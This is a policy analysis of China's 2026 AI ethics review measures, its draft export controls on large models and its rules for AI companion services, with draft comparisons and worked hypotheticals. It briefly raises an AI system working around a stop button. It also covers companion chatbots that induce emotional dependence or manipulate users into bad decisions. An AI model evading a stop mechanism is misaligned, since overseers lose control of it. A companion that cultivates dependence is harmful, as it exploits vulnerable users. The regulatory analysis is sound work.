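Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), the official English announcement, calls the new text a "trial guideline". The wording is stronger than that label suggests, with many provisions on what organisations "shall" do. But GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* shows that the ministries issued it as a joint notice to lower authorities, not as a signed order. Like the labelling measures, it therefore ranks below a departmental rule in form.

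### What changed from the draft

MIIT consulted the public from 7 August to 22 September 2025 on a draft, according to Digital Policy Alert. CSET's English translation of the draft is titled *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026).

| Subject | Draft, August 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets up a committee | Organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" | Organisations that the 2023 ethics rules oblige to have one |
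| Risk assessment | Intended use, misuse and abuse | Expected use |
| Privacy | No separate criterion | A criterion of its own |
| Outside service centres | Could review a project and also re-review it | Cannot do both for the same project |
| Laws named for penalties | One | Four |
| Projects needing expert re-review | Three kinds | The same three kinds |

Most of the changes in the final text make the measures stricter. The exception, which matters most for frontier risk, is that applicants no longer have to raise misuse in their risk assessment, though a committee can still ask about it. Developers don't expect their models to help someone build a weapon, so an assessment of expected use can leave that danger out entirely. MIIT's official explanation doesn't mention that the misuse requirement was deleted, although it describes deepfakes as a growing ethical risk, and the harm from deepfakes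 comes largely from misuse.

### Committees and applications

The measures refer back to the 2023 rules, which require an ethics committee at AI organisations whose research involves "sensitive" areas of ethics and let other organisations decide whether to set one up. Neither text defines "sensitive". Geopolitechs overstates the duty in its introduction, which says that every university, research institute and company developing AI must set up a committee.

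An ethics committee needs at least seven members, including experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Some members must come from other organisations. If a developer has no committee, or has one that can't carry out the review, it hires a service centre, a specialised body that local authorities or ministries set up and supervise.

The head of the project applies by submitting a plan, the risk assessment with arrangements for monitoring and emergencies, and a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity. The plan covers the project's purpose, funding, algorithms, data sources, test methods, intended products and expected users.

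### What the reviewers consider

The committee or service center concentrates on six subjects:

- **Human well-being:** whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its risks are reasonable given the benefits.
- **Fairness:** whether the choice of training data and the design of the system are sound, and whether the developer has taken steps against bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation".
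- **Controllability:** whether the system is robust, meaning that it copes with open environments, extreme situations and interference, and whether users can control, guide and intervene in its basic operation.
- **Transparency:** whether the developer reasonably discloses the system's purpose, logic and potential risks, and uses effective means to make it explainable.
- **Accountability:** whether logs record enough to trace what happened at each stage, and whether the staff are qualified.
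- **Privacy:** whether the developer protects private data well enough.

None of the six criteria deals with prohibited content, so the ethics review differs clearly from the chatbot test. According to CSET's introduction to the draft, the reviews should confirm that a technology doesn't endanger lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". The second aim is hard to find in the criteria, but the scope of the measures includes "public order", which could cover it.

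The measures require reviewers to consider robustness, controllability, transparency and accountability, but set no thresholds, so two committees could reasonably disagree about the same system. Xinhua overstated this requirement in May when it reported that models must maintain these properties. The controllability criterion comes closest to addressing loss of control. Reviewers applying it would catch a system without a stop button, but it doesn't require them to consider whether a system might work around the button.

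### Decisions and deadlines

The reviewers have 30 days from accepting an application to approve it, refuse it or require changes. On the last option the English translation is misleading. Geopolitechs has "approval after modification", but the Chinese text says 修改后再审, which means that the project must come back for another review after revision. (The list of decisions is open-ended, so a conditional approval may still be possible.)

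At least five committee members must attend, and under the 2023 rules approval requires the votes of two-thirds of those present. An applicant who objects has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the grounds are good, the committee decides again within seven working days. Most approved projects get a follow-up review at least once a year, and the committee can then suspend or end the project.

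There are two faster routes. Two members can review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, or a small change to an approved plan. If either member gives a negative opinion or the two disagree, the case goes to the full procedure. In a public emergency, the whole review should normally take no more than 72 hours.

### Projects that need a second review

Three kinds of development project need a second review by outside experts:

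1. "human–machine integration" systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions, or life and health
2. models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness
3. highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health

The list covers autonomy, emotion, health and public opinion, but each with a qualification. A system that affects emotions is listed only if it also counts as human–machine integration, which the measures don't define. In the 2023 list this item came directly after brain implants, so the drafters may have had devices in mind more than chatbots. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) nonetheless cites the risk of emotional dependence as one reason for putting the measures into practice. An autonomous agent that does office work probably isn't listed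 unless its mistakes could endanger someone.

A provincial authority or a ministry appoints the panel, which has at least five leading specialists in the field plus experts in areas such as ethics and law. Members of the committee that did the first review can't take part. The panel checks whether the first opinion was lawful and reasonable, taking into account the "actual situation" of China's scientific development. That phrase could allow some leniency toward projects of national importance. Approval requires the support of two-thirds of all the experts, and the panel normally decides within 30 days.

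The second review may be unnecessary if a system already needs a filing or licence under the rules on algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, and officials check ethics as part of that process. MIIT says this exemption reduces the burden on companies. The exemption will mostly benefit projects in the public opinion category, since those services have to file anyway. Geopolitechs claims that companies must show proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but none of the 37 articles contains this requirement.

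A laboratory that trains a powerful language model and never releases it has nothing to file, so it can't use the exemption. If the laboratory's own ethics committee decides that the model could sway public opinion, the project needs an outside review before development starts. The measures could therefore cover in-house frontier models that the filing system misses, but the trigger would be their potential influence on public opinion, which has little to do with weapons or cyberattacks.

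### An autonomous ventilator

If a private company wanted to develop software that runs ventilators in intensive care and changes the settings without waiting for a doctor, the project would belong in the third category because a mistake could kill a patient.

The company's committee accepts the application on 1 March and has until 31 March to decide. Five of its seven members attend, so approval needs four votes. They find that a nurse would have to go through three menus to take back control, and on 20 March they ask for changes and a new review. The company adds a manual switch and a log of every adjustment, and the committee approves the new plan on 25 April.

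The company applies to the provincial authority for the second review on 1 May. The authority appoints seven reviewers, made up of five specialists, an ethicist and a lawyer. Five of the seven must agree, and the company should have their opinion by 31 May. The committee then makes the final decision. If the committee approves the project on 5 June, the company has 30 days to enter it on a national register, and the first follow-up is due by early December. If the company later wants to use the software on newborns, both reviews start again because the risk has changed substantially.

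This works reasonably well because the reviewers can see the main danger in the plan. They often can't do so for a general-purpose model, because its developer may not know what it can do until training is finished, months after the approval. The project head must report new risks promptly, but otherwise the next scheduled review could come after the model is on the market, since the measures don't require a separate approval for release.

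### Independence and penalties

The developer appoints the committee and pays for its staff and offices. The developer must also take "effective measures" to keep the committee independent. Outside members should help with this, although the rules don't set how many are required. If a developer uses a service center instead of a committee, it chooses which one to hire. Partners in joint projects can accept each other's reviews, so they could in principle all rely on the most lenient partner's review.

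The committee also decides whether a project is on the list for expert review. This is probably the weakest point in the system, because a developer can avoid outside experts if its own committee reads the list narrowly.

Organisations must register their committees and their listed projects with officials, and report on both every year by 31 March. But nobody has to publish the committees' decisions, so customers and outside researchers can't see which projects were approved, or why.

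Starting a project without the required approval is a violation, as is obtaining approval by fraud. The measures set no fines of their own but refer officials to the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, so the penalty depends on whether one of those laws, or another, punishes the conduct. Under the 2023 rules, organisations are also the first to investigate suspected violations within them, unless the suspect is the organisation itself or the person in charge of it.

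### A real check or self-certification?

Geopolitechs calls the procedure "quasi-administrative approval" and compares it to the regulation of drugs and medical research. It does resemble the regulation of medical research, since hospitals also review their own studies through ethics committees, but it differs from drug regulation because a drug company can't approve its own product. For listed projects, though, the review is probably a real check, because the state picks the experts, going ahead without their approval is a violation, and a project can be stopped after it has begun.

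For everything else, the procedure is close to self-certification. The developer's own committee applies broad criteria to the developer's account of the risks, and officials learn the result mainly from an annual report. The review may still do some good, because a committee with a competent lawyer and a stubborn outside member can improve a project, and engineers who have to write down how a user would stop their system may notice that it gives users no way to do so.

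Even in medicine, the ability of ethics review committees varies widely, Liu Junrong, a medical ethics scholar at Guangzhou Medical University, told China Science Daily in August 2026. He said committees without the right specialists should at least hire independent advisers, and he warned researchers against complying only in form. AI companies will probably find ethics review harder, since most have less experience of it than hospitals do.

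The enforcement record before the measures isn't encouraging. Ethics review was already compulsory for some AI projects throughout 2025, but Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of that year, found that local penalties in AI cases mainly concerned content and missing filings.

MIIT began a six-month pilot of the system on 1 June 2026 in the provinces that host national AI pilot zones, according to MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026). GMT8 Press' *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has launched the Artificial Intelligence* lists expert reviews of high-risk projects and help for organisations setting up committees among the pilot's tasks. At the launch, Global Times' *GT Voice* welcomed the pilot as a shift from advocating ethical norms to implementing them, though there was not yet any implementation to assess. On 26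 August, MIIT said it was organising review work in several cities, Beijing News reported.

It is unconfirmed whether any committee or expert panel has refused an AI project under the measures. The pilot is also supposed to produce more than five standards and a database of ethics risk cases, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*. The standards could give committees the thresholds they lack, and the database, if MIIT publishes it, could show outsiders for the first time how committees decide.

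## Release of powerful models and the draft export controls

Ethics review doesn't include a separate approval for release, and as of December 2026 no other Chinese rule in force appears to make release depend on how dangerous a model's abilities are. The closest is a draft export control list from October 2026, which would require a licence to export the core technology of the largest or highest-ranked Chinese models. The commerce ministry presents the list partly as a safety measure, but most of its details on large models seem better suited to keeping valuable technology in China.

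### Published weights and the filing system

The generative AI measures of 2023 regulate services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that runs a chatbot keeps the model on its own servers and sends users only the answers, so officials can test, correct or suspend the provider. But many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training. Other developers can then run and adapt the models on their own machines, within the terms of the licence (Shivam 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

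Uploading model weights doesn't appear to count as offering a service, so a developer that did nothing else would probably not have to file anything. Most large developers also run a chatbot, so officials have usually seen test results for some version of the model. The filing system also covers companies that build public chatbots on downloaded weights, but not people who run the model privately or abroad. Those users matter most for frontier risk, since someone planning a cyberattack has no reason to launch a public chatbot.

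A developer also can't undo the publication of a model's weights. If a company finds that its chatbot helps people write malware, it can block the accounts involved or shut the service down the same day. A developer that has published the weights can take down its own download page, but it can't see how anyone uses the existing copies. TC260's framework warns that it also can't repair those copies or stop users from removing the safeguards. A licence helps only against users whom the developer can identify and sue. A regulator that wants to influence a release therefore has to act before publication.

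### What developers did in 2026

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a Chinese developer delaying publication on safety grounds. Z.ai launched the model on 14 August 2026 through its own coding products and its API, a connection that lets other software send requests to a model. According to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, the company planned to publish the weights about two weeks later, after more safety evaluation and hardening. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Z.ai delayed the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had intended. The weights went online on 28 August.

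Z.ai also kept some control through the licence. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that certain companies selling access to the model must undergo a security review by Z.ai if their revenue exceeds a threshold. The condition is sensible for large hosting companies, which have contracts and reputations to protect, but it does not restrain a criminal who downloads the model.

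A staged release like this usefully lets the developer watch how people use the model while it can still be changed. But two weeks is short, and the result was apparently modest. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, judged the released model's safeguards to be weak.

It is less clear whether a regulator asked for the delay. Cornelißen and IlSoftware.it both report the company's reasons, and neither mentions a request from officials. Officials may have asked privately, but publishing the weights on 14 August would not have broken any obvious rule. The delay is therefore better evidence of the developer's caution than of regulation.

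Other developers face the same choice. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 had also raised concerns about that model's behaviour. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was hiring internationally for a "major AI safety push" by October, according to a headline in The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*. More safety staff could improve a company's testing, but they may not have the power to stop a launch, and no Chinese rule requires the company to give it to them.

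### The draft list of 16 October

China has kept a catalogue of technologies subject to export control since 2001. Global Times' *China updates tech export control catalogue* describes its three levels. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence to export restricted ones, and can export anything else freely if they register the contract. In 2020 Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

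On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), counts six proposed bans and 17 licensing requirements among the AI entries. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) summarises them. The bans include:

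- AI that generates malicious code and changes it to avoid detection, if it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems
- models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive legal class of data
- high-performance agents for highly sensitive settings, such as defence

The technologies that would need a licence include AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, some agent and chip design technologies, and methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips. They also include translation technology for Chinese and ethnic minority languages, which has no obvious connection to frontier risk.

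The entry on large models matters most for release. It covers a model's "core technologies", including its weights, source code and architecture. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds key checkpoints (versions saved during training) and techniques for making training and use more efficient. A model falls under this entry if it meets any one of three tests:

| Test | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
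|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training | None, by estimate; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max |
| A place in the global top ten | Uncertain, since the draft names no ranking body |

The estimates in the first two rows come from the research group Epoch AI, as cited by ChinaTalk. The third test is the broadest, because a model could qualify through its overall performance, a specialised ability, how often people use it, its safety performance or its training efficiency. Rankings often disagree, so a developer may not know whether its model is covered until it asks.

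Another entry requires a licence for models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class than core data. This requirement is separate from the size test, though The Straits Times treats the two as one, so a small model could need a licence because of its training data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal report an exception if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the total and the developer meets several other conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing the data. A second exception applies if the data is lawfully available to the public.

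### Two hypothetical models

Suppose a company builds a general chatbot model with 2.5 trillion parameters. It uses a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text, so that 80 billion parameters are active at a time. The company trains it on 30 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token:

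6 × 80 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations

This is about a seventh of the first threshold, which the company would need to train the model on roughly 208 trillion tokens to reach. But the second test counts all 2.5 trillion parameters, including the inactive ones, so the company needs a licence to export the weights even if the model is mediocre and harmless.

The second model specializes in biology. It has 300 billion parameters, 30 billion of them active, and a laboratory trains it on 20 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a twentieth of the threshold. During internal tests, the laboratory finds that the model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen.

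The biology model is far from meeting either numerical test. It could still need a licence if it ranked among the world's top ten in a specialised ability, but it would have no public rank if the laboratory never submitted it for public evaluation. The laboratory could then probably sell the weights abroad without a licence, unless it had trained the model on core or important data. The draft also bans exports of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous, but it isn't clear whether the ban would cover a model that can explain them.

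GLM-5.3 would fall below both numerical thresholds, even though its developer held it back because of its cyber abilities. IlSoftware.it reports that it has about 744 billion parameters, well below the threshold of 2 trillion, and no Chinese model had reached the computing threshold. A future model like it could still need a licence under the top-ten test or the entry on finding vulnerabilities.

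### Cloud access and open weights

A licensing requirement for large models wouldn't stop foreigners from using them. In a Q&A of 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce's spokesperson says the key question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign customer who sends questions to a model and gets answers back hasn't received the technology.

| How a foreign user gets a covered model | Treatment under the draft |
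|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | No licence |
| Lightweight version on a local device | No licence |
| Provider's own cloud abroad | Export; automatic licence possible |
| Customer's or another company's servers abroad | Export; probably an ordinary licence |
| Newly published open weights | Export; automatic licence possible |
| Weights already public | No licence |

The fourth row could matter commercially. The Straits Times notes that Z.ai offers its products on American cloud services such as Amazon Web Services. Putting a covered model on Amazon's computers would be an export, and it wouldn't clearly qualify for the easier treatment given to models on a provider's own cloud.

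For open weights, the ministry promises automatic licensing that would "basically" let a company export as soon as it reports. The application would still give officials advance notice and might give them a chance to object, but Akin notes that the ministry hasn't released all the details. Automatic licensing would cover only technologies that need a licence, not banned ones. Anything already in the public domain would be exempt, even if it falls in a banned AI category, such as a malicious-code tool that somebody had already published.

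ChinaTalk observes that the exemption also gives companies a reason to publish models above the thresholds before the list becomes final. Rushing would be an unfortunate side effect of any safety rule, because it leaves developers less time to test.

### Registration and adoption

One part of the announcement already applies to companies. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register with the commerce ministry, and this requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It also covers exports that were already under way on 16 October. etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists the announcement's four triggers: transferring ownership of a technology abroad, licensing its use abroad, handing ownership or control to a foreign entity, and any other case the ministry specifies.

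Jincheng Tongda & Neal reads the second trigger as including the licensing of a model's weights to a foreign customer. The trigger could also cover open weights, since a public licence authorises foreigners to use them. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. A cautious developer would probably register before publishing a covered model. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether the duty applies, and the ministry's Q&A mentions no penalty for those who get it wrong.

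ChinaTalk links the third trigger to Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. Under the new system, officials could use export controls on a similar sale, because the controls cover technology in China even if the parent company has moved. Ting Peng, a Shenzhen trade lawyer quoted in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026), advises companies to check acquisitions and international licensing deals for the same reason.

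Comments on the draft closed on 15 November 2026. Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described it as a draft two days later, and the ministries do not appear to have adopted it by early December. That would be normal, since the previous revision took more than six months, from 2 January to 15 July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. At the same pace, the AI list would become final in late April 2027.

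China adopted export controls on some legged robots and their software on 30 November, effective 29 December, but these are separate from the AI list. Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026) reports that they rest partly on the rules for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The technology catalogue belongs to a different legal regime.

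### Is this a safety rule?

The commerce ministry gives safety reasons for the AI entries, citing attacks on critical infrastructure, the danger of non-state actors getting hold of the technology, and the need to keep AI under human control. These reasons fit the text of the cyber entries well. A ban on exporting malicious-code technology and a licence requirement for vulnerability discovery both address what a person could do with the technology, and they belong under frontier risk.

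The large-model entry is a poor fit. American governments have used its threshold of 10²⁶ operations for both safety rules and export controls, so the threshold alone doesn't show which purpose the draft serves. ChinaTalk traces it to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and California's law SB 53, which attach safety reporting duties to it, and to a rescinded American export rule. Under the Chinese draft, a developer whose model crosses the threshold has to apply for an export licence, but doesn't have to test the model for dangerous abilities or improve its safeguards. The developer can also supply the same weights to any customer in China without a licence under this list.

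The top-ten test is even harder to explain as a safety measure. A model could need a licence because it ranks among the safest in the world. It could also drop out of the top ten when competitors overtake it, while remaining just as capable of helping with an attack. The ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. This makes sense if the aim is to protect a competitive advantage, but an old model that can help make a weapon is still dangerous.

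The draft's mix of export controls and automatic approval for open-weight releases makes most sense as industrial policy. A rule against misuse should be strictest about publishing a dangerous model to the whole world, and a rule meant only to keep technology at home wouldn't encourage companies to give it away. Open models have won Chinese companies users and trust abroad, and the draft preserves that advantage while giving officials more control over private sales, foreign takeovers and unpublished techniques. State media are fairly open about the commercial motive. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* cites analysts who name preventing the outflow of core technologies as a purpose alongside national security.

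Chinese officials may not see protecting intellectual property and protecting security as separate aims. ChinaTalk, which classes the large-model controls as mainly intellectual property protection, quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi tied such protection to national security. Under the broad meaning of *anquan*, a rule against losing a valuable model to a foreign competitor can be a security rule. But that would not make it a rule for preventing severe harm from frontier models, and the large-model entry mostly isn't one.

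The draft export controls could still become the basis for a safety check on powerful models. Under the draft, developers of the largest models would have to go to the state before exporting their weights, which the filing system doesn't require. Officials could make approval depend on a test for dangerous abilities and refuse automatic licences to models that fail it. For now, exporters must register the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value of the deal, among other things, but apparently not safety test results.

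## Rules for AI companions

AI companions are chatbots that play a lasting part in a user's emotional life, for example as a friend, a romantic partner or a dead relative. On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued interim measures on these chatbots, officially called "human-like interaction services", and the measures took effect on 15 July. City-Yuwa (2026), a Japanese law firm that translated the full text, lists the measures as a numbered joint order, the usual form of a departmental rule. The labelling and ethics review measures were only joint notices, so the rules on emotional dependence now have a firmer legal basis than either.

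American cases partly prompted the rules. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) reports that Chinese policy discussions often cite a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a character on the platform Character.AI. TC260's framework had also listed dependence on human-like AI as a risk in September 2025, three months before the CAC published its draft. The concern moved quickly from a voluntary framework to a binding rule, although the American cases might well have led to one anyway.

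There were also domestic worries. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors. Over 20% tended to depend on AI instead of thinking for themselves, and a similar share preferred chatting only with AI to talking to real people. The figures don't show whether AI made these children withdrawn or whether they were already withdrawn when they started using it.

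*‘I still miss him’* (Fu, 2026) reports that many Chinese suspect the government also wants more births and sees AI boyfriends as competition. The measures give this suspicion only limited support, since they tell providers not to replace real social contact but let adults keep AI partners.

### Which services are covered

The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style, and provide sustained emotional interaction such as care, companionship or support. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research tools are exempt as long as they don't involve such interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) adds that the measures don't address foreign providers and probably don't apply to them.

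The draft had covered any "emotional interaction" with humans. Singer and Sheehan pointed out that this could include nearly every public chatbot, since most will respond emotionally if a user prompts them to.

### From the draft to the final text

The CAC published its draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. Huanqiu (2025), the Chinese-language website of Global Times, carries the whole draft, which differs from the final text in several important ways:

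| Subject | Draft | Final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Sustained emotional interaction, with exemptions | Looser |
| Emotional dependence | Providers may not design for it | Providers also may not induce it by catering to users excessively | Tighter |
| User threatens suicide | A human takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes and offers help | Looser |
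| AI partners and relatives for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | Banned | Tighter |
| Other companion services for minors | Guardian's consent at any age | Guardian's consent under 14 | Looser |
| Simulated relatives for older users | Banned | Allowed | Dropped |
| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent for all of them | Separate consent for sensitive personal information | Looser |
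| Reporting serious risks to the authorities | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan | Tighter |

AI Safety in China concludes that the final version removed requirements that would have been hard for companies to meet at scale, while strengthening child protection. This fits most of the changes, including the one to the rule on training data. Almost all Chinese AI companies train on users' conversations, and Singer and Sheehan had predicted that the CAC would soften or remove that rule. But the fines don't fit, and neither does the new ban on inducing dependence, which also protects adults.

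The draft's opening principles also included preventing "abuse and loss of control", but the final text omits the phrase. It probably referred to services becoming unmanageable, not to an AI escaping human control, so the omission is weak evidence of how regulators view frontier risk.

### Emotional dependence and users in crisis

Providers may not design their services to addict users, control their minds or replace their social contact. The ban on excessive catering to users goes further, because it concerns the effect on the user and doesn't seem to require officials to prove the designers' intent. Providers must also be able to warn users about overdependence, guide them on emotional boundaries and protect their mental health.

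The concrete duties are milder. A provider must tell users that they are talking to an AI, and repeat this in a pop-up or similar notice if they show signs of dependence. After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind them to watch their time, whereas the draft would have required it to tell them to take a break. Users can ignore these reminders. If they ask to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not try to keep them talking.

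A provider's duties toward a user in crisis increase with the danger. If the provider notices extreme emotions, its system must produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If a user clearly shows an intention to commit suicide or faces a major financial loss, the provider must step in to help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers therefore have to collect these contact details at registration. The draft required this only for minors and older people, but the final text does not limit the requirement to those groups.

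### Minors and older users

Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner, a virtual relative or any other "virtual intimate relationship". A 15-year-old can apparently still have an AI friend without a parent's consent, unless officials count friendship as an intimate relationship.

Providers must identify minors and switch them to a special mode that has time limits and regular reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of use, block particular characters and limit spending. Providers also need a complaints channel because some adults will be wrongly identified as minors. For users identified as minors, the measures ban content that could lead them to copy unsafe behaviour, develop extreme emotions or pick up bad habits.

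Older users get much less protection. Providers must guide them toward healthy use, display risk warnings prominently, and respond promptly to their questions and requests for help. The CAC dropped the draft's ban on simulating an older user's relatives, and the final measures encourage companionship services for the elderly. The ban would have protected people who might confuse the simulation with the real person, but it would also have stopped a widow from talking to an imitation of her husband. The final measures leave a large group with mostly guidance and warnings, since China has 323 million people aged 60 or over, more than half of them without children at home.

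### Content duties in the same measures

The measures also continue the older kind of regulation, in some cases within the same article:

| Part of the measures | Content control | Users' welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited activities | Subversion, separatism, "historical nihilism", violations of socialist core values, obscenity, rumours | Encouraging suicide, verbal abuse, inducing dependence, manipulating users into bad decisions |
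| Training data | Must comply with socialist core values | Sensitive personal information needs separate consent |
| Management | Technology and staff to manage content | Dependence warnings and plans for emergencies |
| Security assessment | Handling of training data | Crisis response, time spent, age groups, protection of minors and older users |

The list of banned political content grew between the draft and the final text. The additions include incitement to subvert state power and "historical nihilism", the party's term for accounts of history that challenge its own. This probably changes little in practice, because companion services must also comply with the generative AI measures, which already ban such material.

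Even so, most of the new duties concern users' welfare. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, argues that regulators now look beyond content compliance to AI's effects on people's psychology, behaviour and relationships. That seems right for these measures, since a companion could avoid every forbidden political subject and still break the rules by making a user dependent on it. The 2022 algorithm rules already banned addictive design, but the earlier rules for generative AI had only a vague duty on addiction.

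### The security assessment and penalties

A provider must assess its service and send a report to the provincial cyberspace authority when any of these happens:

- It launches a companion service or adds a related function.
- New technology changes the service significantly.
- The service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.
- A risk arises that could affect national security or the public interest.
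- Officials at provincial level or above ask for an assessment.

The user thresholds are the same as in the draft. Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, had about 345 million monthly active users in March 2026, according to Just Security. The measures don't specify whether to count users of the whole app or only of its companion feature, but this hardly matters for Doubao, because the feature would have reached the threshold of 100,000 monthly users if one in 3,450 of the app's users had used it. A new app needs an assessment at launch whatever its size, so the thresholds matter mainly for services that were already running in July or have grown since.

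The assessment is less exact than the pre-launch test for chatbots. It has no question bank or pass mark, and, as Just Security points out, emotional dependence isn't a separate category. Officials would have to infer dependence from figures such as time spent on the service. TC260 has invited proposals for a supporting standard, which could provide better measures.

The measures do not require official approval of the report before launch. Provincial officials review the reports every year, can order a provider that skipped the assessment to carry one out, and can inspect its premises. App stores must check each app's assessment and filing, and refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

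Officials first punish violations under existing statutes. If those set no penalty, officials can issue a warning, order corrections and have the provider suspend new registrations. If the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation endangers life or health and causes actual harm, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. Even the maximum fine, about US$30,000, is trivial for ByteDance, so losing the service would be the more serious penalty.

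### What the companies did

The largest providers withdrew features on or shortly before the day the measures took effect. Tencent's Yuanbao removed its custom AI characters on 30 June. Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen followed in July, according to *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026). Both apps had let users create characters with a fixed personality and tone. The companies called these characters "agents", although many were companions and not the task-performing systems covered by the May opinions. On 3 July Doubao announced that it would close the feature on 15 July. The next day Qwen gave users until 10 July for human-like and user-created characters, and until 15 July for its other agent functions.

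Doubao's notice mentioned only "product function adjustments", while Yicai's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* reports that both companies cited uncertainty about the new rules. Accounts also differ on what happened to old conversations. TechNode (2026) reports that users of both apps could view them during a transition period and that the data would be unrecoverable after 15 October. Chen writes that Qwen users would lose access at the shutdown. This difference matters because the measures require providers to let users copy their chat records.

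The measures still let companies offer companions to adults. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate app for chatting with AI characters. The move makes commercial sense because it helps keep Doubao, a general assistant, outside the measures. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told Fu that she doubted the rules would substantially disrupt companion services, since companies were working on alternatives.

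Maoxiang's protection of minors looked patchy. Its privacy policy of 15 July stated that the app "may" require age verification, but otherwise largely relied on users and guardians to turn on the minor mode. The mode itself was strict. Just Security cites a Beijing Daily investigation that found only four characters still available in it: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a classical Chinese tutor. But a child who registers with an adult's phone number or identity number may never be switched to this mode.

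Smaller companion apps kept running. In July and early August, Just Security and Fu described companies withdrawing features themselves, and neither reported a fine or an official order to close a service under the measures. How officials have enforced the measures since then is unconfirmed. The withdrawals are good evidence that large companies took the rules seriously, but they don't show whether officials will pursue a small app that ignores them.

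### Privacy and vague duties

The crisis duties require some monitoring of very private conversations, because a provider has to notice what a suicidal user has written before it can respond. Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, criticised the draft's provision for a human to take over the conversation. According to Singer and Sheehan, he warned that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse.

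The final text only partly addresses this objection. It drops the compulsory takeover and the explicit duty to assess each user's emotions and level of dependence. But providers still have to detect danger and signs of dependence, and they now need contact details from users generally. The measures require them to protect privacy while doing this but don't specify how. Contacting a guardian could also make things worse for a teenager who is in distress because of abuse at home. The duty to intervene is defensible when someone's life is in immediate danger, because a loss of privacy is then usually the lesser harm. The measures would be better if they allowed a provider to contact a crisis service instead of the family.

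The rules' vagueness is harder to defend. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the final text leaves its concepts and the position of the regulated parties unclear, and uses too simple a test of who is vulnerable. They propose a general definition with a list of examples, separate duties for direct and indirect providers, and attention to a user's mental state. The last proposal is sensible, because a depressed 30-year-old may need more protection than a cheerful 70-year-old.

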